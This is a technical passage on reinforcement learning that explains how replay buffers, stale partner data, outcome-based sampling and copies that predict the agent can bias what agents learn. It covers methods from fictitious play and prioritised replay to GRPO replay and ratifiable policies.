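Learning only from data about its latest opponent can also mislead an agent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat its current opponent will play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock again against scissors. In a passage quoted by Inverse, DeepMind researchers describe an agent "chasing its tail" because it forgets. One solution they give is to play against a mixture of all earlier strategies.

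This idea goes back to *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player chooses the best reply to the average of its opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the players may keep changing their moves, but averaged over all rounds, each player's share of each move approaches one third. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) explains that these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in certain classes of games, including two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

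That guarantee does not help players find the better of two equilibria. If both players in the lifting game get the original rewards and each initially expects the other to lift 70% of the time, neither ever lifts.

Heinrich and Silver turned fictitious play into a deep learning method, *neural fictitious self-play*. Each agent has two networks, each with its own memory. One network uses Q-learning on the most recent 200,000 steps to learn the best reply to the other players. The other learns to imitate the agent's past best replies, from a memory of 2 million, and so represents the agent's average policy. In each episode, the agent follows its best-reply policy with probability 0.1 and its average policy otherwise.

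The second memory is a *reservoir*. A full reservoir of K records keeps the nth record to arrive with probability K/n, replacing a random old one. Every record so far is then equally likely to be in the memory. If a partner in the lifting game joined in 50% of its first 1,000 rounds and 90% of the next 9,000, the joining rate is about 90% in a buffer of the latest 1,000 rounds and about 86% in a reservoir of the same size.

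Even here, the data about opponents come from a recent window. They describe average behaviour because the opponents play their average policies 90% of the time. Each player therefore uses long memory for its own policy and has less need for old records of its opponents.

In Leduc poker, neural fictitious self-play approached an equilibrium. Its exploitability, a measure of how much the best possible opponents would win against the learned policies, fell to 0.06. Learning diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a sliding window, and results were noisy when they used a reservoir that favoured recent records. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, the method came close to the strength of the best programs, which relied on human expertise.

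### Leagues of past players

DeepMind used a similar principle in AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a game where strategies also beat one another in cycles. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes AlphaStar's *league*, a growing collection of players to which the learning agents periodically add frozen copies of themselves. The main agents train against themselves and all the past players, so they cannot improve against the latest opponents by becoming weak against old ones. "Main exploiters" look for weaknesses in the main agents, and "league exploiters" train against all the past players.

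*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. The paper warns that simple self-play is unlikely to discover every useful strategy, and that the strategies it finds may not work against people. A league can preserve old strategies, but only ones that its members have played. DeepMind also used supervised learning to train the agents that started the league, and an exploiter can return to that starting point when it adds a copy of itself to the league (DeepMind, 2019).

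### Practising with less skilled partners

In a competitive game, old opponents are useful because someone may use their strategies again. In a cooperative game, old partners can stand in for less skilled ones. Much of the evidence comes from versions of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many dishes as they can. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but drastically worse when paired with a model of a human player.

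Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed *fictitious co-play* in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately, each with a copy of itself and from different random starting weights. They saved each agent at three points: before training, when it reached half of its final reward, and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved partners, whose policies stayed fixed. Including the early versions required no extra partner training.

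The table shows deliveries per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner, averaged over five kitchens and five training runs. "Varied networks" means the training partners also differed in network size and in whether they had memory.

| Test partner | All saved versions | Finished versions only | Finished versions, varied networks | All versions, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
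| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

Removing the early versions more than halved deliveries with the model of human players. The number of partners does not explain this, since an agent trained with the saved versions of only four self-play agents (12 partners in all) made 8.4 deliveries, while the agent trained with 32 finished partners made 4.7. The large gain with untrained agents is less surprising, since fictitious co-play trains with partners of that kind.

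Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent made the most deliveries on average, significantly more than teams whose agent had trained only with finished partners. The comparison also included agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human players. People preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all of these, although the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

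People stood still for much of the game, which partners in ordinary self-play rarely do by the end of training. Fictitious co-play included partners that did this, and its agents were better at moving around people.

A saved policy has an advantage over a saved record because it responds to whatever the new agent does, while a record shows only how a partner responded to an earlier agent. The new agent in fictitious co-play also had a memory, so it could adjust to its partner's skill during a game, much as the agent in the lifting game could after watching its partner once.

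### When old partners are noise and when they are a sample

Whether stale data are harmful depends on the partners the finished agent will meet. Foerster and colleagues' weights turn old experience into an estimate for the current training partner, which is the right target if deployment partners behave like that one. But suppose half of the deployment partners are beginners who join 50% of the time and half are experts who join 90% of the time. Their average is 70%, the same as in the uncorrected buffer, so the agent should work alone and earn 3. Weighting the data would raise the estimate for lifting to 3.6, so the agent would lift and earn 2.8 on average.

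Experience with old partners is therefore noise if nobody in deployment will behave as they did and the agent cannot tell them apart from current partners. It is useful if beginners, or opponents with old strategies, will appear again. The proportion of each kind of partner in the training data still matters when the agent must act before it can judge its partner. In fictitious co-play, a third of the training partners are untrained agents, but the method gives no reason to expect a third of human players to resemble them. It works in Overcooked because the agent can observe much of its partner's behavior within one game.

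### Differences that old versions do not cover

Saved versions of self-play agents differ mainly in skill and in arbitrary habits, such as which way they walk round a counter, but people also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so the training partners learn to cook only onion soup. When a person tries to cook tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent disrupts the plan. Adding more saved versions of the same partners would not help, because none of them cook tomato soup. The paper recommends including partners with varied preferences, even preferences that lower the score.

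*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that deliberately creates varied partners. It trains each new partner to do well when playing with itself but badly with the earlier ones, which pushes it towards a different way of coordinating. A partner could meet that goal by sabotaging any game in which it recognises that it isn't playing with itself, so CoMeDi also rewards partners for doing well in games that mix the two kinds of play. In a study with human players, CoMeDi was the only method to beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner, though the evidence for the difference was modest (p = 0.045).

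*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model that can produce new partners for an agent to practise with. Developers can first train the model on simulated agents, then adjust it with a small amount of human data. This makes the practice partners more like real players, and it takes fewer human games than training an agent from scratch would.

The agent's exploration also affects how much it learns from varied partners. In *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (2026), Pedersen and Crandall compared ε-greedy training with a two-phase method. The agent first chooses actions entirely at random and learns a model from the results. It then always takes the action that this model rates highest, and learns its final model from the new data. The random choices influence which actions the agent takes in the second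 phase, but their results are not in the final training data.

Pedersen and Crandall score each agent separately with cooperative and uncooperative partners, and count only the lower score. In the lifting game, with partners who always join or never join, an agent that always lifts scores 0, and so does one that always works alone. An agent that lifts once, and continues only if its partner joined, scores 0.9 over ten rounds. Agents using the two-phase method scored higher than ε-greedy agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt on a grid and a more complex social game. The ε-greedy agents tended to fixate on one strategy, which then supplied most of their data. However, all the agents chose among ready-made behaviours, and random exploration is far more informative with these than with individual movements.

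## Choosing which experiences to replay

A standard replay buffer samples every stored experience with equal probability. The agent has little left to learn from many of them, so developers often have it replay some experiences more than others, or relabel failures so that it can learn from them too. If the choice depends on how an experience turned out, lucky outcomes can be far more common in the training data than they will be in deployment.

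### Replaying the largest errors

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrated the case for choosing which experiences to replay with a walk of n steps. At each step, one of two actions ends the episode, and only the last step gives a reward. An agent that moves at random succeeds once in 2ⁿ attempts, or once in 65,536 if n is 16, so uniform replay would hardly ever sample a success.

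Their method, *prioritised experience replay*, favours experiences that the agent predicted badly. The priority pᵢ of record i is the size of its last prediction error δᵢ (the bracket in the Q-learning update), plus a small constant. The agent draws the record with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

With α at 0 all records are equally likely, and with α at 1 the chances are proportional to the priorities. To correct for the uneven draws, the agent multiplies each update by a weight

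wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of records. The correction is complete when β is 1 and absent when β is 0. Schaul and colleagues set α to 0.6 and raised β gradually from 0.4 to 1, on the assumption that a small bias matters little while the policy is still changing.

An early version without weights improved DQN's scores on 41 of 49 Atari games and raised its median score from 48% to 106% of human performance. The weighted version raised a stronger agent's median score from 111% to 128% across 57 games. In a test on a few games, correcting fully throughout training slowed early learning but sometimes led to better final results.

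### When the surprise is luck

Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its true value is 1. If the agent's estimate is correct, its error is 99 after the rewarded outcome and 1 after the other. With α at 0.7, the rewarded outcome makes up 1% of the records but 20% of the draws. An agent that kept learning from these draws without correction would arrive at an estimate of 0.2 × 100 = 20.

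Full correction gives the lucky outcome a weight of 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 and the others a weight of 0.99/0.8 ≈ 1.24. The estimate is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1, which is correct. With β = 0.4, the weights are 0.30 and 1.09, and the estimate is 6.5.

In practice the proportions shift during learning, because a higher estimate makes the zeros more surprising. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, worked out the result. An agent that minimises squared errors with prioritised replay learns, on average, as if it drew uniformly and minimised |δ| to the power 2 + α − αβ. A power of 2 leads to the mean, and anything higher gives outliers extra influence. In this example, the estimate Q settles where

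0.01 · (100 − Q)^m = 0.99 · Q^m, with m = 1 + α(1 − β)

The table gives the estimate for both cases, with α at 0.7.

| β | Lucky outcome stays at 20% of draws | Draws follow the current errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the lifting game, failure is the rarer outcome, so the bias makes the agent too pessimistic about lifting. If partners joined in 85% of rounds, lifting would earn 3.4 on average. Without correction, the agent would value it at 2.94 and work alone. With β at 0.4, it would value lifting at 3.09 and choose to lift.

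Prioritising can also make stale experience more harmful. Schaul and colleagues note that recent records tend to have larger errors, which favours fresh data, but if a partner has improved, its old failures produce large errors again. In the earlier buffer where half of the lifts were out of date, uncorrected prioritising would lower the apparent value of lifting from 2.8 to 2.49.

These figures assume squared errors. DQN usually limits the influence of errors larger than 1, which biases estimates towards common outcomes. For the action that can give a reward of 100, uniform replay would then give an estimate of about 0.01, and uncorrected prioritised replay about 0.45. Both are too low, but the prioritised estimate is closer to the true value.

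Fujimoto, Meger and Precup therefore recommend choosing the priorities and the error measure together. Their version samples records with errors below 1 uniformly and limits the influence of larger errors. It beat ordinary prioritised replay in 9 of 10 Atari games, by 53% on average. In simulated robot control, uniform replay with an equivalent error measure did as well as their version, so the uneven sampling added little. On the hardest of those tasks, the same agent scored 5,629 with ordinary prioritised replay and 6,438 without it.

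### Separating luck from what the agent can still learn

Prioritised replay can fall into the same trap as a curiosity bonus for prediction errors, since a random outcome stays surprising forever. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead set the priority to

½ · log(1 + E/A)

where E is the estimated uncertainty that more data could remove and A is the estimated randomness that would remain. As the agent learns the true odds of the lucky outcome, E shrinks towards zero and so does the priority.

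They tested this on five actions with the same average reward but different amounts of noise. Error-based replay kept drawing the noisiest action and learned less accurate values. The new priority did about as well as one based on each estimate's distance from the correct value, which an agent would not normally know. Across 57 Atari games, the new priority also produced a higher median score than error-based priorities did in an otherwise identical agent, although each game had only three runs.

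However, noise may not be the main weakness of prioritised replay. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested replay methods on a chain of 50 states with a reward at one end. With a table of values, prioritising helped an agent evaluate a fixed policy. When the agent had to find its own policy, uniform replay was at least as good as all three prioritised methods. One of those methods averaged out noise by learning the expected error, but it still did no better than uniform replay in control tasks.

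Panahi and colleagues suspect that neural networks add a different problem. Replaying the rewarding end of the chain too often raises the network's estimates for nearby states, which creates new errors and makes replay even more uneven. Updating the target network less often reduced this effect. Their tasks were much smaller than Atari games, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Still, handling noise better does not guarantee better decisions.

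### Storing a failure as a success

*Hindsight experience replay*, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, helps agents that can pursue many goals. If a robot sets out for one place and reaches another, it also learns from the trip as if the second place had been its goal. Each time the agent draws a record, it keeps the original goal with probability 1/(k + 1), where k is usually 4 or 8. Otherwise, it replaces the goal with a state it reached later in the same episode.

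Suppose a short road to the goal stops the robot for good 75% of the time. Let k be 4 and, for simplicity, let the substitute goal always be the place where the trip ended. Of 100 draws from trips down this road, 20 keep the original goal, and the robot arrived in 5 of those. The other 80 get the substitute goal. In 20 of these the robot arrived, so the substitute goal is the same as the original. The remaining 60 become successful trips to wherever the robot stopped. In total, 40 draws carry the original goal and 25 of them are arrivals, so the road appears to work 62.5% of the time instead of 25%. If a longer road always worked but its delay reduced its value to 0.5, the robot would wrongly take the short one.

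Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that relabelling causes no such bias if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every target, since an action that led somewhere once will lead there again. For random environments, they give a counterexample in which one action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling makes the action look like a good way to get there. The agent therefore learns to always choose that action, whatever its goal.

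Their own method, δ-DQN, directly calculates the effect of reaching a goal, without substituting goals. It has no bias in random environments, but its updates are noisier. Another method, ARCHER, gives relabelled and original goals different fixed weights, but a fixed weight is the same for a lucky arrival as for one that the robot could repeat.

Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, kept the relabelling and corrected it with importance weights. They mix substitute goals from the trip with goals drawn at random, regardless of what happened on it. If a share λ of the goals is random, a record gets the weight

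f(g | s, a) / [λ · f(g | s, a) + (1 − λ) · f(g | s′)]

Here f(g | s, a) is the probability that relabelling would pick goal g after action a in state s, and f(g | s′) is the same probability once the next state is known. On the short road, the first is 0.25, and the second is 1 after an arrival and 0 after a stop. With λ at 0.5, arrivals make up 62.5% of the mixed records and get a weight of 0.4, while stops get a weight of 2. The weighted share of arrivals is 0.625 × 0.4 = 25%, which is correct. Without the random goals, no relabelled record would combine this goal with a stop, so no weight could restore the missing stops.

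In one simulation, a car trained with ordinary relabelling learned to run red lights, while one trained with USHER waited. A simulated robot that threw a ball in uncertain wind succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% without it. On a physical robot whose shortcut was sometimes blocked, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and ordinary relabelling reached 4, but there were too few trials to show much. The two methods performed equally well on robot-arm tasks without randomness.

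USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. It worked best when Schramm and colleagues kept the weights between about 0.77 and 1.3. With those limits, the short road would still appear to work about 50% of the time. Their proof excludes hidden information, such as a partner's type. The wind in the throwing task was also hidden, because it stayed the same throughout each throw. USHER still did better there, but it underestimated its own rewards.

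### Imitating one's best episodes

An agent can also learn by copying its actions from its most successful episodes. *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an agent that imitates a stored action only if the return that followed was higher than the agent's current value estimate. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent picked up a key once and quickly learned to do it again, which led it to a door with another reward. *Match or Replay* (2026) reports that replaying rewarding experiences improves exploration and stability.

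Unlike the key, which is always there, a partner may be generous only some of the time. Suppose a partner gives the agent a reward of 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest, while working alone always gives a reward of 3. After 1,000 episodes of each, the agent's ten best episodes will probably all be ones in which the partner was generous. If the agent copies them, it will approach this partner every time and average 1 per episode instead of 3.

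Comparing returns with a value estimate does not solve this. If the agent correctly expects 3, each gift beats the estimate by 97, and the agent copies the approach that preceded it. Imitation does not use the 99 disappointing approaches at all. Working alone never beats the estimate, so the agent does not imitate it. The ordinary reinforcement learning updates still include the failures, so the outcome depends on how strongly the developers weight imitation.

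*Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018) acknowledges that random outcomes can make it hard to find the best policy by copying the best episodes. It proposes training a group of agents that must visit different situations, so that at least one is more likely to find the best policy. The paper tested this method on a choice between two random sources of reward. But developers still have to identify the best agent, and choosing the one with the highest single score would repeat the mistake of relying on the best episodes. With gifts this rare, measuring the average reward to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 400 rounds.

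### Sharing surprising experiences between agents

Agents that learn together can share selected experiences. Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) found in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* that sharing random experiences between two agents gave no improvement, but their best selection method reduced the number of episodes needed by 51%.

Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used prediction error to choose which experiences agents share. In the main version of their method, SUPER, each agent compares the error on every new experience with the errors on its last 1,500. If the new error is in the top 10%, for example, the agent copies the experience into every other agent's buffer. The table shows total rewards in three team games, each measured at a different point in training.

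| Game | No sharing | SUPER |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 181.4 | 454.5 |
| Battle | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial-Pursuit | −719.8 | −506.3 |

In Pursuit, agents that shared all their experiences did slightly worse than agents that shared none, and agents that shared between 1% and 10% did best. Sharing randomly selected experiences did not significantly improve performance in Pursuit or Battle. The shared-experience method of Christianos and colleagues, which shares all experiences with importance weights, took about ten times as long to catch up in Pursuit.

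SUPER requires that the agents have the same actions and observations, and that the environment respond to each agent in the same way. It also assumes that an experience that surprised the sender will be useful to the receiver. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not expect this assumption to hold if the agents are very different.

Even among identical agents, this selection can skew the data. Suppose four agents in the lifting game each lift 1,000 times and see partners join in 90% of rounds. The most surprising tenth of each agent's rounds is its 100 failures. After the agents share these failures, each buffer holds 900 successes and 400 failures, so partners appear to join only 69% of the time. Lifting then appears to earn 2.77, so all four agents work alone. The weights used in prioritised replay would not help, because they correct for how an agent draws from its buffer, not for which experiences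 went into it. The experiments in the three games measured rewards during training, so they do not show how often this happens or how much harm it does.

### Replay in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. In one common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an attempt's *advantage* measures how far its reward is above or below the average for the group. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is highest when the model succeeds half the time.

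Generating attempts takes a lot of computation, which is one reason to reuse them. *RLEP* (2025), as described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), adds verified successes from earlier runs to the new attempts at every update. *ExGRPO* (2025) favours problems of medium difficulty. On Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model for such problems, training on new attempts alone collapsed. Replay kept training stable by letting the model reuse "lucky hits", correct solutions it had found early on. *ExGRPO* also varied the share of replayed data. With only 25%, the buffer grew, but the method retired few additional problems from replay.

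*Buffer Matters* (2026) describes several other designs, including ARPO, which uses stored successes only when every new attempt has failed, and DOTS, which keeps reusing recent valid attempts and discards the oldest first. It also warns that mixing attempts from different stages of training adds noise and can make training less stable. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by lowering an attempt's priority as it ages. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) prioritises attempts with large advantages, sets an age limit and keeps new attempts in the mix.

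In asynchronous training, the data may come from a slightly different model even without a replay buffer, because some machines generate attempts with an older copy while others update the current one. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that the benefit of letting those copies get older soon diminishes, whereas replay directly reduces the number of new attempts needed and can make updates less noisy. It also notes that replay alone does not guarantee better results for the same computing time.

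Two copies with identical parameters can also assign different probabilities to the same text, because the software used for writing text and the software used for training may round numbers differently. These differences build up over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens (the units of text a model writes) is 1% more likely under the training copy, the importance weight for the whole answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Developers can *truncate* the weights at an upper limit, much as Foerster and colleagues clipped theirs, but this leaves some bias. Suppose an answer's probability has risen from 1% under the old copy to 10% under the current one. Its correct weight is 10, but a limit of 2 makes it count as 2% of the data instead of 10%.

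*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) tested how much a model can learn from stored attempts alone. Repeating the original reinforcement learning on them generally caused a collapse, possibly because the updates keep lowering the probability of old mistakes long after the model has stopped making them. A fresh copy of the same base model, trained to imitate all the stored attempts in their original order, right or wrong, matched the performance of the original training. Imitating only the attempts from the last few steps was often enough. The result suggests that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding better behaviour to imitate. But a model that imitates every attempt will also learn any bad habits the original model developed during training.

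Replaying successes is safer for maths problems with checkable answers than for interactions with partners. A checker always gives the same answer the same score, so a lucky solution would succeed again even if some of its reasoning is wrong. A simulated customer might accept an offer once and refuse it the next time, so replaying only the acceptances would make the offer look better than it is. *RLEP* evaluates its method on three sets of competition maths problems and leaves other domains to future work. Its results therefore cannot show how replay affects a model's behaviour towards partners whose responses vary.

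## Partners that copy or predict the agent

Some partners respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. A copy of the agent shares its policy, and a partner that has watched the agent or examined its code can predict what it will probably do. The partner's response then has probability μ(b | s, π) instead of μ(b | s), where π is the agent's policy, and this probability can change whenever the agent learns.

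*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. In this trial, careful driving looks better because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time to each journey. But if a company deploys many cars that always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer than the trial suggested and some of the safety benefit disappears, because the trial didn't measure the effect of having a reputation for careful driving.

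### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

Bell and colleagues named these environments after Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

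The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has a similar structure. Two identical agents choose at the same time, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 2. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its copy's by 2.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that outcomes must depend on the choice causally, not merely evidentially. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the box or what its copy does, so under this theory the agent takes both boxes and defects. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what the agent could expect on learning that it had taken that action. Taking one box is evidence that the predictor filled it, and cooperating is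 evidence that the copy cooperates too, so an agent following this theory usually takes one box and cooperates.

The strength of that evidence depends on how well the agent knows itself, as *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent knows that it either always cooperates or always defects, but not which. It can then expect 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. If it instead considers every probability of cooperating equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate that the copy will cooperate only from 1/2 to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. It can then expect 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 from cooperating and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from defecting, so even an evidential reasoner should defect. An agent that knows its exact probability of cooperating learns nothing about its copy by choosing, and should also defect.

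### What exploration measures between copies

In ordinary training, each copy draws its action separately from the shared policy. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's average reward is

2q − p

Copies have the same policy, so q = p and each earns p on average, which is 1 if they always cooperate and 0 if they always defect.

In the training data, however, defecting earns more than cooperating. Suppose the policy cooperates 90% of the time. A copy that happens to cooperate earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, while one that happens to defect earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Training therefore makes defecting more likely, which lowers the cooperation rate p for both copies. Defecting earns exactly 1 more at every value of p, so this continues until both copies always defect and earn 0.

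The formula changes at a rate of −1 if only the agent's own p rises, and at a rate of 2 − 1 = +1 if p and q rise together. Separate samples show only the −1, because the partner's policy stays the same while the agent's action varies. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* similarly argues that once the policy is fixed, the action one player draws gives no evidence about the action the other draws.

Ordinary noise in partners' actions can make cooperation look unrewarding, but with copies, the comparison between cooperating and defecting stays misleading even if they hardly explore. When the copies cooperate 99% of the time, cooperating earns 0.98 and defecting earns 1.98.

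Copies can fare better in the lifting game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where every starting point leads towards defection. If both copies get the original rewards and already lift more than three quarters of the time, training pushes them towards always lifting. Copies that start by acting at random still learn to work alone, so the outcome depends on exploration.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the next state and the reward can depend on the policy as well as the state and action. Let q_π(a | s) be the total reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s, if its environment responds to policy π and the agent follows π afterwards. A policy is *ratifiable* if, in every state,

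π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) = max q_π(a′ | s)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′. In other words, the agent could not do better by changing a single action while its environment kept responding to the same policy. When both players in a symmetric game follow the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p earns 10p on average when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. For any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more, but the policy's overall average is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. The table compares the best policies with the ratifiable ones, with average rewards in brackets.

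| Problem | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always take one box (10) | Always take both (5) |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Always cooperate (1) | Always defect (0) |
| Lifting game with a copy | Always lift (4) | Always lift (4), lift 75% of the time (3), never lift (3) |

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a policy that is ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the agent eventually takes only the actions it values most, apart from a vanishing share of exploration, and that if its policy converges to some π, its value estimates converge to the true values q_π.

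Tabular Q-learning and Sarsa meet the second condition if exploration never stops, learning rates shrink in the usual way, and the environment responds to the policy without sudden jumps. The theorem also covers neural networks whose estimates converge to the true values, though this convergence is not guaranteed. The theorem does not cover methods that adjust action probabilities directly, but the calculation with 0.8 and 1.8 shows that they face the same pressure.

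Without endless exploration, the theorem guarantees only that the actions the agent keeps taking are equally good. An action it has stopped trying could be better. An agent can therefore keep taking one box indefinitely without ever trying two, earning 10 per round instead of 5. Untested beliefs about a partner usually reduce an agent's reward, but here testing them would lead the agent to a worse policy.

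### A problem with no stable answer

Every environment that responds continuously to the policy has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. In the puzzle *Death in Damascus*, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

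An ε-greedy agent can't follow this policy, because it always favours one action. With ε at 0.1, it stays in Damascus 95% of the time while staying looks better. Staying then earns 0.5 and fleeing earns 9.5, so the agent eventually switches to fleeing. The payoffs then reverse, and it eventually switches back. It averages only 0.95 per round, whichever city it favours.

Softmax exploration can give every action the same probability. In an uneven version of the puzzle, Bell and colleagues found that softmax agents reliably learned the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. But they also built a three-action problem in which even these agents almost surely never converge. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose each action a third of the time. Near that policy, the action the agent takes most often also brings the most reward, so learning drives the agent away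 from it.

### Predictions in the replay buffer

Each record of a round with a predictor contains the predictor's response to the policy the agent had at the time. The agent therefore makes its own records out of date by learning, whereas ordinary stale data misleads only if the partner has changed independently.

Mixing records from different policies can even make the worse action look better, a reversal that statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose half of the buffer comes from a period when two copies each cooperated 90% of the time, and half from a period when each cooperated 10% of the time. In both periods, defecting earned 1 more than cooperating. But nine tenths of the records of cooperating come from the first period, when the partner usually cooperated too, so cooperating appears to earn 0.64. Nine tenths of the records of defecting come from the second period, when the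 partner usually defected, so defecting appears to earn 0.36.

An agent that averages the whole buffer would therefore learn to cooperate, at least for a while. Suppose two ε-greedy copies with ε at 0.1 share a large buffer and start out cooperating. In new records, defecting earns 1.9 and cooperating earns 0.9, so both copies soon switch to defecting. Defecting then earns only 0.1, and because the copies now defect in most rounds, the estimate for defecting falls quickly and they switch back. In the long run, cooperating would have the higher estimate in about 94% of rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the policy never converges. Copies that started out defecting would keep defecting, because their estimates would be −0.9 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting.

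The usual corrections for stale data would end this cooperation. Foerster and colleagues' weights and fingerprints let an agent estimate the reward for each action against its partner's current policy. When the partner is a copy, defecting always has the higher estimated reward, so more accurate estimates would lead both copies to defect and receive lower rewards.

### Predictable exploration

An agent that explores at random learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, as Abram Demski explains in *Predictable Exploration*. If an agent nearly always takes both of Newcomb's boxes, then on the rare occasions when it takes only one, it will usually find that box empty, because the predictor expected it to take both. Demski suggests choosing exploratory actions with a procedure that others can predict, so that the agent can learn what happens when they expect the action.

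If the agent can predict its own exploration, it already knows which action it will take, and its estimates for the other actions may be meaningless. If a partner in the prisoner's dilemma can foresee that the agent will cooperate, the partner can defect, so the agent would learn to defect as well.

To prevent such exploitation, Demski proposes exploring whole policies instead of single actions. One candidate, NicerBot, cooperates slightly more often than it expects its partner to. If a partner cooperates with probability q and NicerBot with probability q + ε, the partner earns 2(q + ε) − q = q + 2ε, so it does best by cooperating as often as it can. The agent could then learn from occasional trials that NicerBot's policy works well. However, Demski notes that some kinds of partner would defect anyway. A shrewd partner might also defect to teach the agent to adopt an even more generous policy.

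Demski suggests addressing the problem of self-prediction by letting an early stage of the agent's reasoning choose the policy. Other agents that think for longer could predict this choice, but the early stage could not predict its own exploration. The drawback is that the least informed stage makes an important decision, and Demski leaves open how early a stage can choose sensibly.

Evolution strategies already explore whole policies, and a commenter on the Kimi post suggests using them with each variant playing against an exact copy of itself. A variant that cooperates 90% of the time then earns 0.9 and one that cooperates 80% of the time earns 0.8, so selection favours cooperation.

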